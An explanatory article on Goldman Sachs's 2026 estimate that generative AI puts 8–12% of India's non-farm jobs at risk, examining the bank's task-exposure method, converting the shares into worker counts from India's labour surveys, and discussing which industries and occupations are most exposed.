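# Goldman Sachs's estimate that generative AI puts up to 12% of India's non-farm jobs at risk

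## What did Goldman Sachs estimate, and how many workers would that be?

Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and software agents, produces text, code, images or speech on request. In July 2026 the investment bank Goldman Sachs published "Gen-AI in India: Jobs Crosswinds, Productivity Tailwinds", a paper by the team of its chief India economist, Santanu Sengupta. The paper estimates that generative AI puts 8–12% of India's non-farm jobs at risk.

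Goldman Sachs sent the full report to its clients. Outsiders know of it from press accounts, which began to appear on 29 July 2026, and from Sengupta's later interviews. The Indian news agency ANI quotes the report at greatest length in *Gen-AI Impact on India Jobs* (2026). According to ANI, Goldman Sachs estimates that generative AI could do 9–17% of the work tasks in India's non-agricultural economy. The bank puts 8–12% of non-agricultural jobs at risk of substitution, expects AI to complement another 42–48%, and describes the rest as "largely unaffected".

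The 9–17% range depends on how complex a task one assumes AI can perform, as Sengupta explains in IANS's *Nearly half of India's workforce could benefit from AI as productivity tool*, another agency story of the same day. It is not a statistical margin of error. ANI gives the share as 13–15% if AI can manage work such as examining financial records or monitoring compliance with regulations, which the bank places at three to four on its scale of difficulty. HRKatha, a news site for personnel managers, calls that the baseline scenario in *Up to 12% of India's non-farm jobs face AI substitution risk* (2026). The low end of the range is for less capable AI and the high end is for more capable AI.

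### Tasks and jobs

A job consists of different tasks, and software may be able to do only some of them. An insurance clerk, for example, may check forms, draft letters, calm angry customers and carry files to another floor. Task exposure is the share of the work, in one job or a whole economy, that an analyst judges AI able to do, and it does not convert directly into a share of jobs.

If AI can do 15% of all tasks in an economy of 100 workers, the number of jobs at risk depends on how those tasks are distributed and on how much of a job AI must be able to do before the analyst counts it as at risk. If the tasks are spread evenly, AI can do about an hour of each person's seven-hour day, and employers probably still need everyone. If they make up the entire work of 15 people, 15 jobs are at risk. If employers can dispense with a worker once AI does half of the job, the same tasks could put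 30 jobs at risk.

Goldman Sachs classifies jobs by how much of the work AI can do, though the press accounts do not give the cutoff. If AI can do a limited part of a job, the bank expects the worker to stay, spend less time on routine tasks and produce more. It calls this complementing the worker. If AI can do a large part, the bank classes the job as open to substitution, because the employer may no longer need the worker. Mostly physical occupations fall into neither group. In a finance example reported by ANI, an analyst still has work to do after AI takes over basic modelling, while a back-office worker who runs basic compliance checks may not.

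The figures also imply that AI could do only a limited share of the work in most of the affected jobs. Jobs that AI could either substitute for or complement make up 50% to 60% of non-farm employment. Even if every exposed task were in those jobs, AI could do an average of between 15% (9 divided by 60) and 34% (17 divided by 50) of the work in them. The 8–12% of jobs at risk are those where exposure is well above that average.

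Between 40% (100 − 12 − 48) and 50% (100 − 8 − 42) of non-farm jobs would be unaffected. The press accounts don't explain how the two job ranges fit together, so the share can't be narrowed further. It would be 44–46% if the high end of each range went with the low end of the other, as might happen if more capable AI turned complemented jobs into replaceable ones. But more capable AI would also reach jobs it had previously left alone, and those would refill the complemented group.

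### What "at risk" means

A job is "at risk" here if AI could largely do it, so the 8–12% is an estimate of how many jobs AI could replace, not a forecast of layoffs. Whether an employer cuts such a job depends on what the software costs, how reliable it is in that office, what customers will accept and whether demand for the service is growing, none of which a count of tasks measures.

Sengupta told Bloomberg Television in mid-August that widespread job losses were unlikely because so many Indians work in physical or mechanical occupations, according to Free Press Journal's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Unlikely To Cause Widespread Job Losses In India*. The bank's report, as quoted by ANI, predicts that AI will "reallocate labour across occupations", with employment shrinking in clerical work and growing in physical trades. This prediction does not follow from the 8–12% estimate, which counts exposed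 jobs but does not measure whether the people in them will find other work, such as operating machines.

The 8–12% estimate also has no timeframe. The sentence ANI quotes on jobs refers only to "the Gen-AI adoption period", without giving a number of years. HRKatha writes of a labour market reshaped "over the next decade", which a reader could easily take as a deadline for the 8–12%, but in the IANS story the ten years apply to the bank's separate estimate of productivity growth. Dividing 12% by ten to get annual job losses of 1.2% would therefore be wrong.

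### India's workforce, and the conversion into millions

Converting the percentages into numbers of people requires a count of India's workers. The standard source is the Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS), the government's household survey of employment. According to the National Statistics Office's *Periodic Labour Force Survey Annual Report, 2025* (2026), 616 million people (61.6 crore) aged 15 and over were at work in 2025, including 416 million men and 200 million women. This is a broad count because it includes both people whose main activity over the previous 365 days was work and people who did at least 30 days of economic activity on the side.

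Agriculture accounted for 43.0% of these workers. Trade, hotels and restaurants accounted for 12.9%, manufacturing for 12.1%, construction for 12.0%, and transport, storage and communications for 5.8%. "Other services", which includes schools, hospitals, banks and government offices, made up 13.1%. The agricultural share was 44.8% in 2024, but the statistics office redesigned its sample in January 2025 and cautions that the two years may not be strictly comparable.

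In 2025, 56.2% of Indian workers were self-employed, 20.2% were casual labourers and only 23.6% drew a regular wage or salary. Farming raises the self-employed share. The National Statistics Office's *Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS) Quarterly Bulletin, April–June, 2026* (2026) puts the salaried share of urban workers at 49.3%. Still, the non-farm workforce covered by Goldman Sachs's percentages includes many self-employed shopkeepers, drivers, tailors and freelancers. If AI replaced the work of a self-employed bookkeeper, the bookkeeper would lose clients, but no company would announce the loss and layoff counts would not include it.

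The conversion takes two steps. Agriculture's 43.0% leaves 57.0% of workers outside it, and 57.0% of 616 million is about 351 million. The bank's percentages then apply to that base:

- 8% of 351 million is 28 million workers, and 12% is 42 million.
- 42% of 351 million is 147 million workers, and 48% is 169 million.

| Goldman Sachs's group | Share of non-farm jobs | Workers, in millions | Share of all Indian workers |
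|---|---|---|---|
| At risk of substitution | 8–12% | 28–42 | 5–7% |
| Likely to be complemented | 42–48% | 147–169 | 24–27% |
| Largely unaffected (bounds) | 40–50% | 140–176 | 23–29% |

These headcounts are not the bank's. ANI, IANS and HRKatha give only percentages, without the survey year or the number of workers that Sengupta's team started from. In the Free Press Journal story, Sengupta put construction and retail trade together at around 40% of "the workforce", which suggests that the team's base was at least similar. In the annual survey, construction plus trade, hotels and restaurants makes up 24.9% of all workers and 44% of workers outside agriculture. Retail is only part of the trade, hotels and restaurants category, so a figure of about 40% fits the non-farm workforce well but is far too high for the whole workforce.

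The quarterly bulletin uses a stricter measure of employment, based on what people did in the previous seven days. By that measure, 566 million people were at work in April–June 2026. Agriculture employed 52.9% of rural workers and 6.1% of urban ones. The bulletin's rural and urban employment rates imply that roughly seven in ten workers are rural, so agriculture employs about 39% of all workers and the non-farm workforce is just under 350 million. The number at risk is again 28 to 42 million.

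Times of Oman's *India's unemployment rate falls to 5.1% in July-September as rural joblessness declines* (2026) reports 579 million people at work in July–September 2026, the most recent quarter. That total had risen, but agriculture's share of rural workers had also risen, to 56.7%. If agriculture's share of urban workers stayed near 6%, the non-farm workforce was somewhat under 340 million, which would put roughly 27 to 40 million jobs at risk. The choice of workforce figure changes the estimate by a million or two, while the bank's own range spans 14 million.

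The annual survey's unemployment rate of 3.1% for 2025 corresponds to about 20 million people, fewer than even the low end of the at-risk group. India has about 145 million salaried workers. If all the at-risk jobs were salaried, they would make up between 19% and 29% of salaried jobs. Not all of them are, since the bank also counts some service and sales workers among those at risk, and many people who sell things in India work for themselves. But office work is mostly salaried, so the share of salaried jobs at risk is very likely higher than the 8–12% average.

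### Opposite headlines from one report

Some news reports emphasized the jobs at risk, while others emphasized the workers who could benefit. Rediff's *How Generative AI Will Reshape India's Job Market* (2026), a story from the news agency PTI, opens with "up to 12%" of the non-agricultural workforce at risk, and HRKatha put the same figure in its headline. IANS led with the nearly half who could benefit. NewKerala ran the IANS story as *AI to Benefit 48% of India's Non-Agricultural Workforce* (2026) and, on the same day, ran ANI's story under two titles. One said 8–12% of jobs would be replaced, and the other said AI would reshape 50% of them. The 50% appears to be the sum of the low ends of the two ranges, 8% and 42%, since the high ends add up to 60%.

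All of these come from the same few numbers, but some omit a qualification. Both 12% and 48% are the top of a range, but only the 12% is given as "up to". The IANS headline uses "India's workforce" and leaves out "non-agricultural", which matters because 43% of the country's workers farm. As a share of all workers, the complemented group is about a quarter rather than nearly half, and the at-risk group is at most 7%.

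"Benefit" is also a stronger word than the bank's. A complemented worker keeps the job and produces more, but either the worker or the employer could gain from the extra output. Business Today's *AI could boost India's productivity more than it cuts jobs* (2026) gave the most reassuring account. Its headline compares a gain in annual productivity growth, about 0.4 percentage points in the bank's baseline, with a share of jobs, but the article gives no common unit in which one could be larger than the other.

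Some details that would narrow these readings are not public. The press accounts do not specify whether the 8–12% applies only to the baseline, in which AI can do 13–15% of tasks, or to the full 9–17% range. If it applies only to the baseline, more capable AI would raise the share above 12%, so 12% would not be the maximum. The accounts also do not specify how much of a job AI must be able to do before the bank classes it as at risk rather than complemented. The best available guide to that threshold is a paper on the global economy that Goldman Sachs published in 2023.

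## How was the estimate calculated?

Goldman Sachs's global economists, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, described their method in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (March 2023). They applied it in detail to the United States and in less detail to the euro area, then extended the results to the rest of the world. The 2026 report on India uses the same kind of difficulty levels and the same division of jobs into substituted, complemented and unaffected, so Sengupta's team very probably started from this method, though how much they changed it is not public.

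### Scoring an occupation

The estimate uses data from O\*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each of some 900 occupations. O\*NET divides work into about 40 broad activities, such as getting information, scheduling or inspecting equipment, and surveys people in each occupation about them. On the survey form, *Appendix G OE Work Activities Questionnaire Sept 2021* (2021), respondents rate each activity's importance to their job from 1 to 5. Unless they mark it "not important", they then rate the level at which the job requires it from 1 to 7, guided by example tasks along the scale. Goldman Sachs uses this second rating as the difficulty level in its estimates.

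Hatzius and colleagues (2023) reviewed existing research on the likely uses of generative AI and classed 13 of the activities as open to automation. All 13 involve handling information: getting, processing, analysing, recording and explaining it, checking it against rules, estimating quantities, keeping knowledge up to date, monitoring processes, identifying objects and events, scheduling, planning, and general administration. Every other activity counts as zero, however simple it is. Hatzius and colleagues count 39 activities in total, while Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) count 41 in their review for the O\*NET programme, *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*. Hatzius and colleagues do not explain the difference.

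Even within the 13 activities, AI gets credit only for work up to a certain difficulty. In their base case the economists set this ceiling at level 4. Some of the example tasks in their appendix show where it falls:

| Activity | Low (level 1 or 2) | Level 4 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Following a standard blueprint | Reviewing a budget | Studying international tax law |
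| Checking compliance | Seeing whether forms are complete | Assessing a complicated insurance claim | Ruling on a complicated court motion |
| Scheduling | Booking patients into a fixed timetable | Planning shifts for a large shop's sales staff | Planning a conference with parallel sessions |
| Administration | Routine paperwork | A small firm's tax forms | Directing staff benefits at a large company |
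| Monitoring | Seeing whether bread is baked | Testing electrical circuits | Checking a patient in critical care |

Level 4 therefore includes a good deal of skilled office work. But O\*NET's levels describe how demanding an activity is for a person, which can be quite different from how hard it is for software. A chatbot can summarise international tax law (level 6) more easily than it can tell whether bread is baked (level 2), which takes a camera or some other sensor. A ceiling of 4 nevertheless excludes the tax law task and includes the bread task.

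The economists then calculated how much of each occupation's work AI could do, as an average weighted by importance and complexity. They do not print the formula. The simplest reading is that an activity's weight is its importance multiplied by its level, so that:

*task exposure = total weight of the exposed activities at or below the ceiling ÷ total weight of all the activities in the job*

On this reading, an important and demanding activity counts for more than a minor and easy one. The weights do not measure time, so a clerk might spend two hours a day on filing that adds little to the clerk's score because it rates low on both scales. Goldman Sachs's *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) nevertheless describes the US result as the share of "all work hours" that AI could automate. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a study of how measurement choices change such scores, weights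 tasks by their relevance and by how often workers perform them. It also counts a task as exposed only if AI could at least halve the time it takes, at equal quality, a test that Goldman Sachs's 2023 method does not apply to individual tasks.

The economists also assume that AI cannot automate any part of an occupation if its workers spend a significant share of their time outdoors or in physical labour. The count would therefore exclude a site foreman's paperwork as well as the bricklaying.

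### From occupations to whole economies

The economists weighted each occupation by its number of workers to produce a national estimate. For the United States, they used an official survey of employment and wages, and found that AI could do 25% of current work tasks. The figure was 46% in office and administrative support and 44% in legal work, but 6% in construction and 4% in installation, maintenance and repair. About two-thirds of US occupations had some exposure, and in most of those AI could do between a quarter and a half of the work.

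For the euro area, Goldman Sachs matched the occupation scores to ISCO, the international classification of occupations, and took the headcounts from Eurostat's labour force survey. The total was 24%, with clerical support workers highest at 45% and craft workers lowest at 4%. This step applies American job descriptions to other countries, so if O\*NET's information on a bookkeeper in Ohio gives a score of 50%, a bookkeeper in Lisbon gets about the same score.

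For the rest of the world, the economists used a rougher method. They adjusted the US and European results for each country's mix of industries and assumed that AI would not affect agriculture in emerging economies. They estimated that AI could do 18% of work worldwide, or the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs. That number adds up parts of jobs, so if AI could do a quarter of the work of four people, that would count as one full-time job, even though all four might keep their jobs.

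### The cut-offs

The steps so far produce a share of tasks. To turn it into a share of jobs, Hatzius and colleagues sorted occupations by exposure:

- At 50% or more, AI is likely to substitute for the worker.
- From 10% to 49%, AI is more likely to complement the worker.
- Below 10%, AI is unlikely to affect the job.

With these cut-offs, 7% of US jobs fell into the first group, 63% into the second and 30% into the third.

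In the 2023 paper, the economists "assume for illustration" these cut-offs, and nothing in it shows that employers start to replace workers when software can do half of the work. They add that the outcome depends on how demand for labour and the content of jobs change once AI saves part of the work. The results are also sensitive to where the cut-offs fall. Office and administrative support averages 46%, so lowering the upper cut-off from 50% to 45% could move a large number of American office jobs from complemented to substituted without any change in what AI can do.

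### What is known of the Indian version

The baseline in ANI's story, *Gen-AI Impact on India Jobs*, is the clearest link to the 2023 method. It is 13–15% of non-farm tasks for AI that can manage difficulty levels 3 to 4. This probably means that a difficulty ceiling of 3 gives 13% and a ceiling of 4 gives 15%, while lower and higher ceilings give the 9% and 17% at the ends of the full range. The 2023 US scenarios vary similarly, from 14% with much weaker AI to 27% with much stronger AI.

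The Indian report's example tasks for those levels, such as analysing trends and relationships in data, do not appear in the 2023 appendix. Sengupta's team may have used a newer or more detailed list of activities, which would be one difference from the earlier method.

For sorting jobs, the press accounts describe the same logic as the 2023 paper but do not print the cut-offs.

### A worked example

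In a made-up example of how the ceiling and the cut-offs interact, 30% of a clerk's work is exposed work at level 3, 25% at level 4 and 15% at level 5. The other 30% is activities outside the 13, such as calming an angry customer.

If AI can manage level 3, it can do 30% of the clerk's job, and the clerk counts as complemented under the 2023 cut-offs. If it can also manage level 4, the share rises to 30% + 25% = 55%, and the clerk counts as at risk of substitution.

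An economy of 100 workers might have 10 such clerks, 45 people in jobs where AI can do 20% of the work, all of it at level 3 or below, and 45 people who do physical work with no exposure to AI. With a ceiling of 4, the share of all tasks that AI can do is (10 × 55% + 45 × 20% + 45 × 0%) ÷ 100 = 14.5%. Of all jobs, 10% are at risk of substitution and 45% are complemented.

| Highest level AI can manage | Exposed share of a clerk's work | Exposed share of all tasks | Jobs substituted | Jobs complemented |
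|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 12% | 0% | 55% |
| 4 | 55% | 14.5% | 10% | 45% |
| 5 | 70% | 16% | 10% | 45% |

Raising the ceiling from 3 to 4 adds only 2.5 points to the exposed share of tasks, but it puts every clerk's job at risk. Raising it again to 5 adds another 1.5 points without putting any more jobs at risk. The cut-off matters just as much. With a ceiling of 4, no job in this economy would be at risk at a cut-off of 60%, but more than half would be at 20%. In a real economy with hundreds of occupations, the jumps are smaller because occupations cross the cut-off at different points, but an occupation with millions of workers can still be reclassified all at once.

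The numbers in the middle row resemble Goldman Sachs's estimates for India, so the bank could have used its 2023 cut-offs there. A rough check supports this. If substituted jobs are at least 50% exposed and complemented jobs at least 10%, then substituting 8% of jobs and complementing 42% requires at least 8.2% of all tasks to be exposed (8% × 50% + 42% × 10%). For 12% and 48%, the minimum is 10.8%. Both minimums are below the baseline of 13–15%.

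These cut-offs fit the bottom of the full range much less well. If only 9% of tasks were exposed, 12% and 48% would be impossible, and even 8% and 42% would require almost every affected job to be just above its cut-off. So if Sengupta's team kept the old cut-offs, the 8–12% most likely corresponds to the 13–15% baseline, not the whole 9–17% range. This check can't confirm that the team kept them, because an upper cut-off of 40% would fit the baseline equally well.

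### How reliable are the scores?

O\*NET's ratings are survey averages, and some are very close to the ceiling of 4. O\*NET's *Work Activities*, a guide to the data file, includes sample ratings of six activities by about 45 executive secretaries and assistants. The average level is 4.33 for getting information, 3.97 for identifying objects, actions and events, and 3.88 for monitoring processes. The 95% confidence interval, the range that probably contains the true average, includes 4 for all three. For getting information, it runs from 3.65 to 5.00. The survey is therefore too imprecise to establish whether any of these three activities is above or below the ceiling.

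With only those six activities, the formula above gives 51% as the share of an executive secretary's work that AI could do, just enough to count as substitution. Getting information, the most important of the six, contributes nothing because its rating is above 4. If the secretaries had rated it 4.0, the result would rise to about 80%. If they had instead rated identifying objects 4.01 rather than 3.97, the result would fall to 28%. A full calculation uses all the activities, so a single rating would matter less, and Goldman Sachs may give partial credit for activities just above the ceiling. But several of an office worker's activities can be near the ceiling at once.

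The meaning of a level also depends on the examples respondents see. For estimating quantities, the middle example on the 2021 questionnaire is how long it would take to evacuate a city in a major disaster, while the level 4 example in the appendix to Goldman Sachs's paper is transport delays from bad weather. Someone who compares an ordinary office job with a city evacuation might well pick a lower level. The ratings can also be old; those in O\*NET's sample date from July 2017.

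The bank's economists chose the 13 activities using their own judgement. Putka and colleagues argue that such judgements are a problem in general because people who know a job well often know too little about AI, and vice versa. Averaging many opinions removes individual errors but not a gap in knowledge that all the raters share.

They also think that task-based studies may have overstated what AI can do to whole jobs. Doing a job well includes things outside a list of tasks, such as helping colleagues or keeping an office running smoothly, and they expect AI to affect these less. Tasks also depend on one another, which a weighted average ignores. If a clerk has to read each file anyway to deal with the customer, software that summarises the file may save much less work than summarising's share of the task list implies.

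Another weakness of the cut-offs is that they depend on how much of a job AI can do, not which part. In the Goldman Sachs podcast *How Will AI Impact the Labor Market*, Neil Thompson of MIT contrasts taxi drivers and proofreaders. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of driving a taxi, knowing the routes. More people could then do the work, so wages fell while the number of drivers rose. Spell-checkers took over the least expert part of proofreading, after which the number of proofreaders fell and their wages rose. A method based only on the exposed share would treat the two occupations the same if their shares were equal, even though employment rose in one and fell in the other.

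Comparisons between exposure measures suggest that the estimate is firmest where it separates physical work from desk work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used three AI models to score nearly 18,000 combinations of task and occupation from O\*NET by how well AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. Across 894 occupations, the scores had a correlation of 0.91–0.92 with a widely used older index by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation fell to 0.38–0.43 once both measures left out tasks screened out as physical work. Some disagreement is natural because the two indexes define exposure differently, but most of their agreement seems to come from separating physical work from desk work.

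Goldman Sachs makes the same separation with its rule on physical jobs. Its estimate that generative AI will leave 40–50% of India's non-farm jobs largely unaffected is therefore probably more reliable than its division of the remaining jobs into substituted and complemented. That division depends on ranking desk jobs against each other, and the measures agree much less on that ranking.

### American tasks, Indian jobs

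The press accounts do not name the source of the Indian task data. The difficulty levels of three to four suggest O\*NET, a US database of occupations. The results use groups from ISCO, the international classification of occupations, such as clerical support workers and plant and machine operators. If the team followed the 2023 procedure, it gave Indian workers the same scores as Americans in the same occupations and changed only the number of people in each occupation.

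American scores could be too high or too low for Indian jobs. An accounts clerk in a small Indian firm may work from paper ledgers, which someone has to scan or type up before software can use them, and may also run errands that an American clerk does not. The American score would then be too high. In a large outsourcing centre, one person may spend all day comparing two fields on insurance forms. The score for an American occupation that mixes this routine work with harder tasks would be too low. Even within one country, an O\*NET average covers many different jobs, as Putka and colleagues point out, and India's mix of tiny family businesses and very large service exporters probably makes an average less informative there.

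Goldman Sachs's earlier figure for India shows how much the matching can affect the result. Business Standard's *Only around 11% of Indian jobs can be automated with AI* reports that the 2023 analysis put the exposed share at 11–12% of full-time equivalent employment. Because that analysis assigned zero to Indian agriculture, which employs about 43% of workers, the figure corresponds to roughly 19–21% of non-farm work. The 2026 baseline is 13–15%, so the bank's estimate of exposed non-farm work fell by about 30% over three years, even as AI became far more capable. A likely reason is that the 2023 extension adjusted only for industry. It would have treated an Indian shop or building firm as if it had the same proportion of office staff as a Western one, while a count by occupation would find fewer office staff in the Indian firm.

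### Why does India have less exposed work but more replaceable jobs?

The estimated share of jobs at risk is higher in the Indian report than in the 2023 paper on the US, although India's task exposure is a little over half as high. In India, AI could do 13–15% of non-farm tasks and substitute for 8–12% of non-farm jobs, compared with 25% of tasks and 7% of jobs in the US.

This is arithmetically possible. In the United States, the 7% of jobs above the upper cut-off account for at least 3.5 of the 25 percentage points of task exposure. That leaves at most 21.5 points for the 63% of jobs in the middle, which AI would complement, so AI could do at most about a third of the work in an average complemented job. In India, with 14% of tasks exposed, 10% of jobs substituted and 45% complemented, the same reasoning gives at most a fifth. India's exposure would have to be concentrated in fewer jobs,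 with a larger share of jobs having no exposure and a smaller share in the middle.

A higher share in India would be harder to explain if the scores and cut-offs were the same. Each occupation would have the same score in both countries, so India could have a higher share of jobs at risk only if a larger share of its non-farm workers were in the highest-scoring occupations. In the 2023 paper, those were mainly administrative and legal. India has a large outsourcing industry, but it also has an enormous number of builders, drivers and shopkeepers. ANI's account includes professionals and service and sales workers among the Indian jobs at risk, but in the euro area average exposure was only 34% for professionals and 15% for service and sales workers.

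Leaving agriculture out of the Indian figures does not resolve the puzzle, because including it lowers jobs at risk and exposed tasks in the same proportion. As a share of all Indian workers, the jobs at risk fall to 5–7%, no higher than in the United States, and the exposed tasks fall to 7–9% of all work.

Part of the answer may be that the bank has changed how it thinks about displacement since 2023. In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong estimated that AI would displace 6–7% of US workers, with a range of 3–14% under other assumptions. That is almost the same as the 2023 figure, but their team examined more than 800 occupations and looked beyond the share of tasks exposed to AI. To judge which jobs were most at risk, the team considered how repetitive the tasks are, how serious AI's errors would be, how the tasks connect, and how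 the value of the exposed tasks compares with wages. In March 2026, Briggs still expected AI to displace 6–7% of workers, over about ten years.

By early July Briggs had raised his US estimate from 7% to 9%, or about 15 million people. *Goldman Sachs Economist Warns AI May Displace 15 Million US Jobs* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, gives the same figure. Briggs explained in the bank's podcast that he starts from a 15% gain in productivity once firms have fully adopted AI, then applies the historical relationship between such gains and the number of workers who lose their positions. This calculation does not use a 50% threshold. India's 8–12%, published later that month, looks less odd beside 9% than beside 7%. However, the US figure is a forecast of how many people will have to change jobs, while the Indian figure is a count of jobs that AI could largely do.

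Another possible explanation is that Sengupta's team used an index of complementarity, which measures how far AI can assist people in an occupation while still needing their judgement, creativity or social skills. In Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026), published three months before the Indian report, the bank's economist Elsie Peng combined its displacement score with such an index from the International Monetary Fund. Customer service representatives and interior designers are both exposed to AI, but designers score higher for complementarity because they do less structured work and have to visit sites. With a similar index, an Indian job with well under half of its tasks exposed could count as at risk if it scored low for complementarity, so less exposure could produce more substitution. However, the press accounts do not mention such an index,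 and the passages they quote explain the division by task exposure alone.

Setting the upper cut-off lower for India would have the same effect. So would new occupation scores that reflect the AI of 2026, if they rose for routine office jobs and fell for others. Goldman Sachs has not published an explanation, and the public figures are not enough to tell which of these possibilities is right. Until it does, it is not safe to assume that the Indian 8–12% and the American 7% measure the same thing.

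## Which jobs and industries are most exposed?

Press accounts rank India's industries by task exposure and by risk of substitution, and the two rankings are easy to confuse. Task exposure is highest in education, media, financial services and professional services, according to the ANI story *Gen-AI Impact on India Jobs*. The risk of substitution is highest in routine IT-enabled services, post and telecom. IT-enabled services are office work that firms do remotely for clients, often abroad, such as call centres, claims processing and bookkeeping. Business Today attributes the risk in these services to "repetitive and codifiable tasks", meaning tasks that someone could write down as a procedure.

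In education, health care, finance and professional services, Goldman Sachs mostly expects AI to help people do their jobs, for example with diagnoses, personalised lessons or data analysis. Teaching is among the more exposed kinds of work in India, but the bank expects AI to help most teachers rather than replace them.

### Exposed industries and replaceable workers

An industry's task exposure is an average over everyone who works in it, while its substitution risk depends on how many of those people have jobs that AI could largely do. Here are two made-up industries of 100 workers each, with the 50% cut-off from Goldman Sachs's 2023 paper:

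| Industry | Workers | Share of each job AI could do | Industry's task exposure | Jobs at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | 100 teachers | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Telecom | 25 billing and helpline staff | 70% | 17.5% | 25 |
| | 75 line repairers | 0% | | |

The schools have much higher exposure, but all the jobs at risk are in telecom.

Business Today lists post and telecom both among the industries with higher substitution risk and among those where productivity will rise only modestly because so much of the work is physical. This may be because AI could replace counter clerks and helpline staff but change little for the people who deliver letters and repair cables.

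Some finance jobs are more exposed than others. If AI builds an analyst's basic model, the analyst still has to choose the assumptions, question a company's managers and defend the forecast to clients. But a back-office employee may spend the whole day checking transactions against rules, and if AI does those checks, the employee has little left to do.

Some evidence suggests that this distinction matters for hiring. In an article for Goldman Sachs, Elsie Peng cites research in which occupations and firms exposed to substitution by AI had fewer job postings, while those with more potential for assistance had more postings and higher productivity. Peng places education workers among those with the most to gain from AI's help. The article does not cover India specifically.

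### How many people work in finance?

ANI reports that financial services account for around 6% of non-farm employment. That is about 21 million of 351 million workers. By comparison, DQIndia's *Nasscom outlook* puts the whole Indian tech industry, including outsourcing, at 5.95 million employees in the 2026 financial year. Nasscom is the industry's trade association.

The official labour survey doesn't show whether the 6% figure is right, because the industry chart in the National Statistics Office's *Press Note on Periodic Labour Force Survey Annual Report, 2025* (2026) groups finance under "other services". That category has about 81 million workers, including those in schools, hospitals and government offices. For the 6% figure to be right, finance would have to account for a quarter of them.

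Banks and insurers alone probably don't employ 21 million people. The figure may include insurance agents, small lenders and others who work on commission or for themselves. Alternatively, Sengupta's team may have used a broader category from India's national accounts, which combine finance with real estate and professional services. But ANI lists professional services separately among the exposed industries, which makes this less likely. Until the bank's definition is public, the 6% is a poor basis for calculating how many finance jobs are at risk.

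### The ranking of occupations

ANI ranks clerical support workers first for substitution risk, followed by professionals, service and sales workers, and technicians. It gives a percentage for each group and describes the clerical figure as that group's share of non-farm employment.

That description doesn't fit the whole list. Service and sales workers are listed at 2%, but trade, hotels and restaurants employ 23% of non-farm workers, a large share of whom sell or serve. HRKatha lists the same four groups in the same order, but ranks them by how far employment will fall. The percentages are therefore probably each group's at-risk jobs as a share of all non-farm jobs. They add up to 9%, which is within the bank's 8–12% range and equals the total gains it projects in physical occupations.

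| Occupational group | Examples | Jobs at risk, as a share of non-farm jobs | Workers, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical support workers | Data-entry and payroll clerks | about 3% | 10.5 |
| Professionals | Accountants, software developers, teachers | about 3% | 10.5 |
| Service and sales workers | Shop assistants, telephone sales staff | about 2% | 7 |
| Technicians | IT helpdesk staff | about 1% | 3.5 |

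The headcounts are these rounded percentages multiplied by the 351 million base, so each could be off by a million or two. Clerks and professionals have the same estimated number of jobs at risk, but India probably has more professionals than clerks. If so, a clerk's job is more likely to be at risk than a professional's.

The number of professionals at risk is nearly twice the tech industry's entire workforce, which includes many people who are not professionals. So most of the professionals at risk must work elsewhere, perhaps in accounting, design or administration. Some could be teachers, even though Goldman Sachs expects AI mainly to complement work in education.

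Call-centre workers are split across three of the four groups instead of having their own row. The ISCO classification counts those who answer enquiries as clerical support workers, those who sell by phone as sales workers, and IT helpdesk staff as technicians.

### Why do construction, manufacturing and mining score low?

HRKatha lists manufacturing, construction and mining as less affected by generative AI because the work is mostly physical. ANI puts task exposure in construction at around 8%. Based on the labour survey's shares, the three industries employ about 43% of non-farm workers, almost all of them in construction and manufacturing.

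Construction's 8% exposure is still more than half of the 13–15% baseline for the non-farm economy. The 2023 method scores physical jobs at zero, so all of that exposure would have to come from staff such as estimators, bookkeepers and office managers. If AI could do 46% of their work, the 2023 average for American office staff, they would have to make up 17% of the industry's workers (8 ÷ 46). That seems high for an industry with so many masons and labourers, so Sengupta's team may have given manual jobs a small score instead of zero.

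Sengupta's argument that physical work shields much of India's workforce is more convincing for construction than for retail. Shopkeepers lift boxes, but they also order stock, keep accounts and advise customers, and software can help with those other tasks. Many Indian shopkeepers are protected because they work for themselves, so no employer can replace them. They could still lose customers if AI makes online competitors cheaper or more convenient. If the 2% for service and sales workers does measure jobs at risk, some of those 7 million jobs are probably in shops.

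### What are IT-enabled services?

Sengupta singled out call-centre roles as the ones at risk in IT services, in the interview covered by Business Today's *AI may reshape Indian jobs, but physical work could offer some protection* (2026). Call centres are the best-known part of IT-enabled services, also called business process management (BPM). BPM firms also run payrolls, process data and keep accounts for other companies. India's first call centre opened in the 1990s with 18 employees serving the American lender GE Capital, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence chatbots replacing India’s call-centre workers* (2025), a Reuters report.

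Estimates of the workforce differ because they count different things:

- The Irish Times gives 1.65 million for BPM, which covers call centres, payroll and data handling.
- The Indian government's policy think tank counts 2 to 2.5 million customer-service workers in 2023, including those in other industries, in NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025).
- Independent on Saturday's *Indian call centres are using AI to sound American* (2025) has an estimated 3 million, but that includes people who develop software.

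All of these are tiny compared with the number of jobs at risk. Even if AI replaced all 1.65 million BPM workers, they would account for only 4–6% of the 28–42 million jobs in the bank's range. The whole tech industry would account for only 14–21%. So at least roughly four in five of the at-risk jobs must be outside the tech industry, which dominates the news about AI and Indian employment. Many are presumably in the offices of ordinary Indian companies, banks and government departments, where the loss of a clerical job is much less likely to be reported.

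Outsourcing jobs typically go to English-speaking graduates, often as their first job, and have drawn people from the countryside to cities such as Bengaluru. They also seem to pay fairly well. Nikhil Gupta, co-founder of the Indian chatbot company LimeChat, told Reuters that three customer-care staff cost roughly 100,000 rupees a month, or about 33,000 rupees each. In the 2025 labour survey, salaried men earned an average of 24,217 rupees a month and salaried women 18,353. Gupta's figure may include costs other than pay, so the real gap is probably smaller.

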